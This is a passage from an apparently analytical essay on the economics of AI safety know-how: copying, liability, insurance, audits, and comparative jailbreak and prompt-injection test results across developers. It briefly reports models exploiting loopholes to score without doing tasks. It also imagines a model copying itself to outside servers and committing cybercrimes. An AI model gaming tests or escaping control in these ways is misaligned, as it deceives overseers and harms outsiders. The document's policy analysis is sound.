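Levin and colleagues warn that stronger protection doesn't always lead to more progress. A bigger reward may encourage several companies to duplicate each other's work. Protection can also slow everyone down when each advance builds on earlier ones. Semiconductors improved rapidly in the 1950s and 1960s, and they think this might have been impossible if the law had strongly protected each innovation.

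A company can also profit from a method that is easy to copy. The economist David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that the profits from an innovation often go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it, such as factories, a sales force or a service network. EMI, a British company, developed the CT scanner but lost the market within a few years to companies such as General Electric, which were better at selling and maintaining complicated hospital equipment.

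In AI safety, the most important of these other assets is the model itself. A specialist firm might design a better probe than Anthropic's, but it couldn't sell the probe directly to Claude's users, because only Anthropic can read Claude's activations. Anthropic could adopt someone else's published design and offer the improvement to its existing customers. If Teece is right, a developer's profit from safety may depend more on its models and customers than on whether its methods are hard to copy. That would favour large developers, but it would give them little reason to do the research themselves if they could wait for others to publish it.

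### What buyers can see

A business can quickly compare how often two models refuse harmless requests by sending both the same thousand requests. Serious failures are too rare to measure this way. In a hypothetical case, a business sends one million requests a year, and a serious failure happens once in 100 million requests with supplier A and once in 10 million with supplier B.

Supplier A has one-tenth the serious failure rate of supplier B, but a business has about a 99 percent chance of seeing no serious failure in a year with A and a 90 percent chance with B. If the business starts out thinking its supplier is equally likely to have either failure rate, a year without failures should raise its confidence in the lower rate from 50 percent to only about 52 percent.

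A rival's visible failure may not help the safer developer either. If one company's chatbot blackmails a customer, other businesses may not know whether competing chatbots are any better. Some may put off using AI altogether, so the safer developer would lose sales too.

Trout similarly distinguishes between frequent and rare failures. Customers often encounter invented facts, which discourages businesses from using AI for important financial work. A developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage, so competition should encourage plenty of research into it. Competition offers less reward for preventing a rare disaster, because a developer that succeeds has little to show its customers.

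Some common problems are also hard to see. Trout mentions chatbots that gradually reinforce a user's delusions, and business systems whose wider effects customers can't easily predict.

Public tests can reveal some rare risks. FAR.AI's jailbreak study, for instance, showed a large difference between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 that few customers would discover for themselves. But a bank choosing a chatbot to answer mortgage questions may have little reason to pay for that difference, because the bank is unlikely to be the victim if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack.

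### What buyers pay for

The best evidence of what businesses pay for is the protection that sellers offer them, since sellers would be unlikely to offer it if customers did not want it. In 2023, Microsoft, Adobe and OpenAI promised to cover certain copyright claims against customers who used their AI products. Trout also lists companies that, by 2025, sold insurance against AI failures or provided related cover. They included Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups, one of them Trout's employer.

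This suggests that businesses will pay to avoid their own losses. Trout notes that the new insurance products cover only small and medium-sized accidents that affect customers. These products provide no evidence that businesses would pay more for a model that is less likely to help someone make a weapon.

Paying for insurance also differs from paying a developer for a safer model, because a business could choose the cheapest model and insure against its mistakes. Insurance would reward developers of safer models only if insurers charged less to businesses that used those models. Trout thinks it is too early to know how these products will affect the care developers take.

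Developers can profit from safety know-how even if nobody pays extra for it. For example, Anthropic's unpublished engineering improvements save it money by reducing the computing power its classifiers need.

Better safeguards can also prevent lost sales. Avoiding the suspension of Fable 5, for instance, would have benefited Anthropic even if no customer had compared the model's safety with a competitor's.

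### When businesses build on someone else's model

Many businesses buy access to a language model and use it in their own products. Tsoy models a market in which one provider supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation. Both the agency and the provider can reduce such mistakes by collecting more training data. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

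c = a + b / (x + yᵖ)ᵝ

Here x is the amount of safety data the agency collects and y is the amount the provider collects. The exponent p is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for the agency's particular task. The cost a would remain even with perfect training. The parameter b sets the cost of mistakes that more data can prevent, and β sets how quickly more data reduces that cost.

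The provider suffers none of these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. In this respect, Tsoy's model supports the claim that buyers pay for safety. However, the provider receives only part of what its work is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra safety training costs $5 million and saves ten agencies $1 million each. If bargaining lets the provider collect 40 percent of the savings, it would earn only $4 million from the training, so it does not do it. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the provider more, but each negotiates separately.

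Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies. They generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with a safer chatbot gains partly by attracting its competitors' customers.

Tsoy also considers markets with several model providers and finds that competition among them lowers fees without changing the amount of safety work. However, this result takes the safety of the alternative model as given. If a rival provider could copy an improvement, the agencies' alternative would become safer too, and the original provider could not charge as much for its own. Know-how that rivals can't copy should therefore earn more, at least when customers bear the losses from mistakes. Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risks.

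### An illustrative model

A simple model can compare what a developer gains from hard-to-copy know-how with what society loses. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose there are n developers, and one does research that lowers its own risk of a serious accident by one percentage point. Each of the others obtains a share s of that improvement, where s is the transfer rate. The developer that did the research gains

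private gain = m(1 − s) + L + R(1 + (n − 1)s)

The market value m is the profit the developer would earn from being one percentage point safer than its rivals. Copying reduces that lead to 1 − s percentage points. The developer also avoids a loss L from accidents with its own system. R is the loss the developer suffers when any developer has an accident, for example because customers lose trust in AI. The research removes one percentage point of risk at the developer and s percentage points at each of the n − 1 rivals, so R is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)s.

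Society gains

social gain = D(1 + (n − 1)s)

where D is the total harm avoided by removing one percentage point of risk at one developer. The market value m does not appear here, because the model assumes that one developer wins its extra business from the others.

The table compares easy-to-copy and hard-to-copy know-how for five developers, with m = 50, L = 20, R = 5 and D = 1,000, all in millions of dollars. A D of 1,000 would fit an accident that did $100 billion of harm, since 1 percent of that is $1 billion.

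| Gain, in millions of dollars | Easy to copy (s = 0.8) | Hard to copy (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from being safer than rivals | 10 | 40 |
| Developer's own avoided loss | 20 | 20 |
| Avoided loss from accidents at any developer | 21 | 9 |
| Total private gain | 51 | 69 |
| Social gain | 4,200 | 1,800 |

Making safety know-how harder to copy raises the developer's gain by 35 percent but cuts society's gain by 57 percent. The higher reward might encourage developers to do more safety research, but developers would have to do 2.33 times as much (4,200 / 1,800) to make up for what rivals no longer learn.

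Whether they would depends on the *elasticity* of safety work, which measures how strongly it responds to the reward. The private gain grows by a factor of 69 / 51 = 1.35, so the elasticity would have to be

log 2.33 / log 1.35 ≈ 2.8

This means a 1 percent increase in the reward would have to produce about 2.8 percent more safety work. If safety work grew only in proportion to the reward, society would gain about 2,435 instead of 4,200. Even if developers did 2.33 times as much work, society would pay for all the extra work and get the same amount of safety.

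The result depends heavily on how much buyers value a safer product. If m were 200, harder copying would raise the private gain from 81 to 189, a factor of 2.33. Safety work would then have to grow only in proportion to the reward. But if buyers could not see any difference in safety, m would be 0 and harder copying would reduce the private gain from 41 to 29.

If s falls by 0.1, the developer gains 0.1 × m from its larger lead and loses 0.1 × (n − 1)R because its rivals have more accidents. Stickiness therefore raises the private return only if m is greater than (n − 1)R, which is 20 in this example.

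Customers notice when a model refuses harmless requests or invents facts, and one developer's mistakes of this kind probably do little damage to the others. So m is likely to be high and R low, and a developer can profit from know-how that rivals can't copy.

But a developer may be worse off if its rivals cannot copy its methods for preventing catastrophic accidents. Customers can hardly compare developers' risks, and a single accident could harm the whole industry. Trout points to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, which provoked severe reactions from the public and regulators against the nuclear industries of the United States and Japan. An AI accident might have a similar effect.

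Even then, each developer would count only its own share of the industry's losses, so it would still do too little research. The nuclear comparison is also uncertain, because customers might abandon only the developer responsible for the accident.

### When outside research requires researchers

The model assumes that rivals learn from published research without spending anything. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal questioned this kind of assumption in *Innovation and Learning: The Two Faces of R&D* (1989), arguing that companies do research both to make discoveries and to understand those made elsewhere. Spillovers reduce the reward for making a discovery, but they also give companies more to learn from, and so more reason to employ researchers.

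Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety research other developers publish in a year would be worth $100 million to a company that could use all of it. The company can use only 10 percent without safety researchers but 60 percent with a good team, so the team is worth $50 million a year, not counting its own discoveries. If the other developers stopped publishing, the company would lose that reason to employ the team.

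Cohen and Levinthal expected this effect to be stronger when outside knowledge is harder to use. A company needs more researchers to adapt a published design to its own model than to download a finished classifier. Hard-to-copy know-how could therefore encourage rivals to invest in safety, but only if its owner publishes enough for them to start from.

Data on American manufacturers, some of it from the survey by Levin and colleagues, supported Cohen and Levinthal's argument. But the data covered research in general, and AI developers might not need many additional safety researchers. An engineer who trains language models already has many of the skills needed to fit a probe, so a company could absorb some safety research with the staff it employs to make its models more capable.

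### When the victims are not customers

In the illustrative model, removing one percentage point of risk at one developer is worth $1 billion to society but saves that developer only $20 million in losses. Making safety know-how harder to copy does little to close this gap, because most of the victims have never bought anything from the developer. Trout imagines an AI model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The victims could not have avoided the harm by choosing a safer supplier.

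Start-ups may have even less reason to prevent rare accidents. A company losing money quickly is more likely to fail by falling behind its competitors than by causing a disaster. Trout argues that this pushes such companies to spend too little on preventing disasters.

Some evidence suggests that researchers share this concern. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have more priority. When the question also mentioned unfair or biased AI decisions as an example, the share who wanted much more priority fell. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The effect of a change in wording is weak evidence for that, and the survey measured opinions rather than spending.

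### Liability

The law could require developers to pay for the harm they cause to outsiders. If a developer in the illustrative model had to pay for an additional 10 percent of the harm from its own accidents, L would rise by $100 million. With know-how that is easy to copy, the private gain would rise from 51 to 151, whereas making the know-how harder to copy would raise it only to 69. Rivals would still learn just as much, so society would still gain 4,200 from each percentage point.

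But a company can't pay more than it has. Trout considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but Trout thought in 2025 that many AI start-ups could not. He was less certain about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. Both have grown considerably since then. An accident that did $100 billion of harm could still cost more than many developers could pay.

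Holding the developer liable doesn't always make products safer. Tsoy shows that if the law moves part of the existing liability from the businesses that use a model to its provider, the provider charges higher fees and does the same amount of safety work. Additional liability can increase safety work, but it can also make the business less profitable. If much of the liability is for accidents that more safety training can't prevent, the lost profit can outweigh the extra incentive and reduce safety work.

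### Insurance

Insurance can make a rare future loss matter to a developer today. If insurers charge more careful developers less, a developer can save money every year by improving its safeguards. Companies that expect to go bankrupt after a disaster have little reason to buy such insurance, so governments may have to require it. Trout cites studies of environmental liability in which companies with limited assets took too little care and mandatory insurance improved results.

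An insurer that covers several developers can benefit when safety know-how spreads. Suppose one insurer pays 10 percent of the harm from accidents at all five developers in the illustrative model. When one of them reduces its risk by a percentage point, the insurer saves $420 million if the know-how is easy to copy and $180 million if it is hard. The insurer has no stake in which developer wins the most customers, so it has a reason to pay for safety research and share the results.

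Car insurers already do something similar by funding a research institute that develops safety technology and publishes ratings of how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Trout suggests that insurers can profit from many improvements more easily than a single manufacturer can. For example, headlights that don't blind oncoming drivers mostly help people in other cars, but an insurer with many customers is likely to insure some of those people too.

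For AI, most of this remains a proposal. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and limit what they pay for any one claim. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI risks more generally. Trout therefore recommends requiring a few major developers to buy catastrophe insurance from a specialised insurer, ideally one owned by its policyholders. Such an insurer might pay for better tests of dangerous abilities, but it probably wouldn't fund a completely new way of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' current products.

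### Audits

Auditors can look for risks that customers can't see. They can check whether a developer's safeguards are running, how much red-teaming it has done and whether it has fixed the faults it found. The six companies that agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 could use good results to attract customers. This would raise m, but only if the auditors published enough for customers to compare developers.

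Governments could also require developers to pass an audit. Tsoy finds that the effect depends on which company must meet the standard. If only the model provider must do more safety work, the businesses that build on its model may do less of their own. In Tsoy's model, total safety work does not increase until the provider does so much that those businesses do none. A standard for the finished product avoids this problem, because their combined work must reach the required level. Both results assume that auditors can measure safety accurately and that governments enforce the rules perfectly. A standard that is too strict could also persuade businesses not to use AI.

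A pass-or-fail audit would give developers little reason to exceed the standard, because customers could not see any improvement beyond it. Published scores would let customers see those improvements, but they would also encourage developers to concentrate on whatever the auditors measured.

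## Whether it leaves some developers less safe than others

If rivals can't copy a developer's safety know-how, their systems may stay less safe than its own. That would put at risk both their users and people who have never used any of these products. Tests show that safeguards differ a great deal between developers. But a company can also have weak safeguards because it chose not to build better ones, so a gap alone doesn't prove that the know-how was hard to copy.

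### Tests of systems

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. In one comparison, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get a system to answer requests about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes with one leading system, because an already public attack worked, but more than seven hours and a new attack with another released six months later. Some of that difference is progress over time, but the institute also found large gaps between systems released at about the same time, with some falling to basic, widely available jailbreaks and others taking specialists many hours. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It does not name the developers.

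FAR.AI's jailbreak study found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's July summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one. That is at least 240 times the $58 for Grok 4.5. Breaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks alone cost only $24.

The leaders are still not secure. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. But according to The Decoder, the UK institute needed only six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

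CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares American models with GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and in more detail, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. It did better against prompt injections, and none of 31 public attacks succeeded. In 2025, by contrast, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to such attacks than American ones.

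CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with their developers' classifiers switched on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without any classifiers, as someone who downloaded them might. The comparison therefore shows what someone could get from each model by misusing it, but not how well Z.ai protects its own online service.

A developer's ranking also depends on the kind of failure tested. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injections best. Attacks on it succeeded 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia. But in tests of whether a model would exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task, another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so 62.8 percent of the time, compared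 with 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than individual systems. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and openness. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 and Mistral lowest with 0.33.

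Most of the index's 37 indicators concern what a company promises, publishes or supports, such as whether it returned the institute's survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that kept strong safeguards secret could therefore score badly. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and cannot check companies' claims. The index does include some test results, mainly in its section on current harms.

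Four of the companies also appear in FAR.AI's study:

| Developer | Safety Index score | Model that FAR.AI tested | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.5 | $58 |

The grades and the test results rank the developers in the same order, but the gaps between them are very different. Google DeepMind's grade is close to OpenAI's, although its model cost at most a fiftieth as much to break, so anyone who wants to know how well a system resists attack needs the test result.

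Published commitments are even weaker evidence. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, mostly voluntarily. They also list Mistral among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, who promised to track and report serious incidents. Yet Mistral came last in the index, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that it improve its weak results on safety tests.

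### Why a developer might have weak safeguards

A developer may lack a safeguard because it is unable to copy one, unwilling to pay for one, or convinced that its model is too weak to need one. Sticky know-how explains only the first case.

The easiest way to test whether a developer is unable to match another's safety is to check whether it uses safeguards that are published and cheap. If it has trained its model to resist well-known jailbreaks and runs a downloaded classifier, but still falls short of Anthropic on safety, it may well lack know-how it can't get. If it hasn't taken even these steps, missing know-how cannot be its main problem.

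Hiring offers another way to test why a developer is behind on safety. If a well-funded developer recruits experienced safety staff and soon catches up, the missing know-how was probably in people's heads. If it recruits them and stays behind, it may lack data or routines that they couldn't bring. If it never tries to recruit them, it is probably unwilling to catch up.

If a developer is unwilling rather than unable to protect its models fully, its protections should also be uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a tester describes a model that took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Its developer clearly knew how to protect a model but had concentrated on one subject. The gap doesn't prove unwillingness, because some subjects, such as cyberattacks, are harder to guard.

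Some developers may reasonably think that a weak model needs less protection. Leading companies reasoned similarly. Bengio and colleagues report that several of them added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A developer with a less capable model has a case for waiting to add such safeguards, but only until its model catches up with those models.

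The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks on them succeeded. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), which suggests that low capability is not the usual reason a model is easy to attack. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into them.

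That conclusion suggests developers are more unwilling than unable, but the two are hard to separate completely, because a newcomer that starts spending today could still be behind next year.

### xAI, Google and DeepSeek

xAI, which makes Grok, does badly on the test of cheap, published safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, anyone could find the components of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes of searching online. Every weakness that FAR.AI found belonged to a known type, and other developers already used published defences against it. xAI could evidently improve protection in at least one field, since the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3 were gone in Grok 4.5.

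The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, though the company did not return the survey, which might have described one. Without such a team, xAI may lack the expertise to use published methods. But it could hire one, so not having a team would mainly be a sign of unwillingness.

FAR.AI has an interest in showing that these problems are fixable, because it promotes its own safety standard. Its evidence supports the claim that xAI could raise the cost of breaking Grok well above $58, but does not show that xAI could quickly raise it to $14,000 with published methods alone.

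Google is a different case because it already has much of the know-how. Kramár and colleagues published their work on Gemini's probes six months before FAR.AI's tests. Google may not have added strong safeguards in every field, or may have set its thresholds to avoid annoying ordinary users. Either would be a choice about what to protect and what to give up for it.

Google might also lack the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI gained from long red-teaming campaigns, either because the two companies withheld them or because such know-how is hard to transfer. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Google told WIRED that it tests its models extensively and uses several layers of protection.

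The evidence against inability as the explanation for weak safeguards is strongest for DeepSeek. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time across all the fields they tested. DeepSeek did not need a rival's secrets to find this weakness, because the attack was already public and had been written for one of its own models.

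DeepSeek could argue that its models need less protection because they trail the leaders. CAISI estimates that the best Chinese models are about eight months behind the best American ones. Anthropic put classifiers around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so a developer eight months behind might have needed something similar by about January 2026. Struppek and colleagues published their results in May.

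This comparison is rough because a model can lag in general ability and still be dangerous in one field. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed reports that government testers still judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

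Another reason for DeepSeek to spend less on safeguards is that it releases its models' weights. A better classifier would protect DeepSeek's own service but not the copies that other people run.

Lack of money is a less convincing excuse, at least for basic testing. Z.ai, which also releases its weights, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first reward programme for jailbreaks, less than 0.1% of Z.ai's revenue. Engineers and specialist testers would cost far more, but investors valued Z.ai at about $65 billion in July 2026. Z.ai's model resisted attacks better than DeepSeek's, although both companies work under Chinese law and can read the same papers.

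Hard-to-copy know-how therefore explains little about why these developers leave well-known weaknesses open. It may explain more of the remaining distance to the leaders.

The hiring test would help settle this, but there is little public evidence. Meta, which has plenty of money to recruit, rose from sixth to fourth place in the Safety Index between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety plan and with rewards for outsiders who find faults related to catastrophic risks. Neither change shows that Meta's models became harder to jailbreak, or that new staff caused the improvement. A proper test would be to run the same attacks on a company's models before and after it hired a safety team.

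### When the weakest developer sets the risk

Whatever causes the gap, its consequences depend on how the developers' risks combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so its height determines how well the whole island is protected. Hirshleifer called this a *weakest-link* public good. With a *summed* public good, contributions add up and it doesn't matter who makes them, as when neighbours pay into a fund for a shared road.

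Protection against deliberate misuse depends on the weakest model an attacker can use. Suppose that four developers' models each take seven hours to break and a fifth developer's takes ten minutes. If one of the first four developers doubles its model's protection to 14 hours, an attacker who can use any of the five still needs only ten minutes. If the fifth developer raises its model's protection to one hour, the attacker needs six times as long.

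The comparison is imperfect because an attacker may not know which model is easiest to break, and each failed attempt gives a developer another chance to notice. The easiest model to break may also be too weak to help, so the risk depends on the protection on the least guarded model that is capable enough for the attacker's purpose.

The leading developers may be the only ones with such a model for a while, and their safeguards would then protect everyone. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by four to eight months. During that time, software companies could fix flaws that the new models can find, and governments could prepare for attacks. After that, an attacker may be able to download a model with similar abilities and no effective safeguards.

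### When risks add up

Accidents combine differently, because nobody is looking for the weakest system. If developers' accidents are independent and their risks are r₁ to rₙ, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that four developers each have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year and a fifth developer has a 5 percent chance.

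| Change | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7% |
| One leader halves its risk | 8.3% |
| All four leaders halve their risk | 6.9% |
| The laggard halves its risk | 6.3% |
| The laggard reaches the leaders' 1% | 4.9% |
| All five halve their risk | 4.4% |

When the risks are small, the overall risk is almost the sum of each developer's risk, so this is close to a summed good. Halving the laggard's risk lowers the overall risk more than halving the risk at all four leaders, because the laggard has more risk to remove. The table also shows how stickiness limits the benefit of a new safeguard. If one leader invents a safeguard that halves its own risk, the overall risk falls from 8.7 to 8.3 percent if nobody can copy it, and to 4.4 percent if everyone can.

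These figures assume that every accident does the same harm. A leader with a more capable model and many more users might cause a much worse accident than the laggard would. In that case, halving the leader's risk could be worth more than the table suggests. Accidents may also not be independent, as when Irregular's clients ran tests in environments with the same fault.

### Whether a safer laggard would speed up

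Giving safety know-how to a laggard might reduce the risk by less than these figures suggest. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe raised this problem in 2022, in a model of countries racing to develop a risky technology. In such a race, each side gains by finishing first and can go faster by accepting a greater chance of disaster. A side that learns how to make fast work safer may then work even faster, which would cancel some of the safety gain.

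For example, suppose the laggard releases five models a year and each release has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident. Its annual risk is about 4.9 percent. A leader then shares a safeguard that halves the risk of each release. The laggard's annual risk falls to about 2.5 percent if it still releases five models, but returns to about 4.9 percent if it releases ten.

The leaders may respond too. Suppose the laggard does cut its annual risk from 5 to 2.5 percent, but the four leaders see it catching up and let their risk rise from 1 to 1.5 percent each. The chance of at least one accident is then 8.2 percent, barely below the original 8.7 percent.

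The objection depends on the lagging developer holding back now because it fears an accident. This could be true of a careful developer. FAR.AI mentions a leading company that delayed a model until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards. Sharing a finished safeguard with such a company would let it release its model sooner. But a developer that already releases models with easily broken safeguards isn't waiting for better ones, so receiving them would not speed it up much. The objection therefore applies least to the developers that most need better safeguards.

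It also depends on what the leader shares. A method for training models more reliably could speed up a trailing developer's other work, whereas a description of a jailbreak mostly helps it fix a fault. And a developer with too few chips to train another model can't go much faster, however safe its methods become.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in races like this. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played an AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Every Unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance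 of ending after each further round.

The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent. Before the experiment, they predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when this maximum was higher, and that people's general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about as often at 60 percent as at 90 percent.

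The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that players tended to copy their opponents. In the fullest statistical models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe next. This effect was statistically significant in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). It also seemed to reverse when the player who was ahead had just chosen Unsafe. Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, partly because Unsafe choices helped them win. Since the researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, another experiment would have to confirm them.

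The experiment tests the effect of race position, not the effect of safety knowledge. Every player had the same two options, and nobody could learn a safer way to go fast or teach it to an opponent. So the experiment can't show whether sharing know-how would make those who are behind more reckless.

If people readily trade extra safety for speed, players should have chosen Unsafe more often when a setback was less likely. They did not do so when the maximum risk fell from 90 to 60 percent. They did seem to choose Unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum was only 10 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant after the first round. This suggests that modest improvements in safety might not make developers much more reckless. The evidence is weak because the players were individuals risking their own winnings, whereas an AI company may put outsiders at risk.

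### Turning a lead into a standard

A lasting lead in safety could also help everyone by showing regulators what is possible. A government can't easily require protection that no company has achieved, since developers can argue that nobody knows how to provide it. That argument is harder to make once one developer has done it. American water-pollution law works this way for many industries. The regulator bases limits on what the best available technology achieves, and each factory can meet them in whatever way it likes.

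FAR.AI has proposed something similar for AI. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards describes common attacks that a leading model should withstand, and several developers already use defences that would meet it. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more closely. In the accident example, a standard that brought the laggard to the leaders' level would cut the overall risk from 8.7 to 4.9 percent.

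A safety lead doesn't have to last for a regulator to base a standard on it, because a single demonstration may be enough. Other developers can meet that standard most easily when the know-how is easy to copy. If xAI and DeepSeek are mainly unwilling to use published defences, a legal requirement could change their behaviour quickly. If they are unable to copy the leaders, the regulator would have to give them more time, make the leaders help them, or keep their products off the market. A ban would reduce both risk and competition, so the leaders would have a commercial reason to ask for a standard that only they could meet.

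A standard that required one company's type of classifier might not suit another company's model. A standard based on test results avoids this problem, but developers could train their models to resist the listed attacks and little else. FAR.AI makes this harder by keeping some of its attacks secret.

Existing laws mostly require developers to provide information rather than meet a particular level of protection. WIRED reports that California and New York have passed laws requiring leading developers to publish safety reports, and that an Illinois law will soon require outside audits of their safety practices. A company with weak safeguards could comply with a reporting rule by describing them accurately.

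A national standard would do more to prevent accidents than to prevent misuse. Each developer that meets it has fewer accidents, whatever companies elsewhere do. But an attacker can download a capable model from a country without the standard, and that model's developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.
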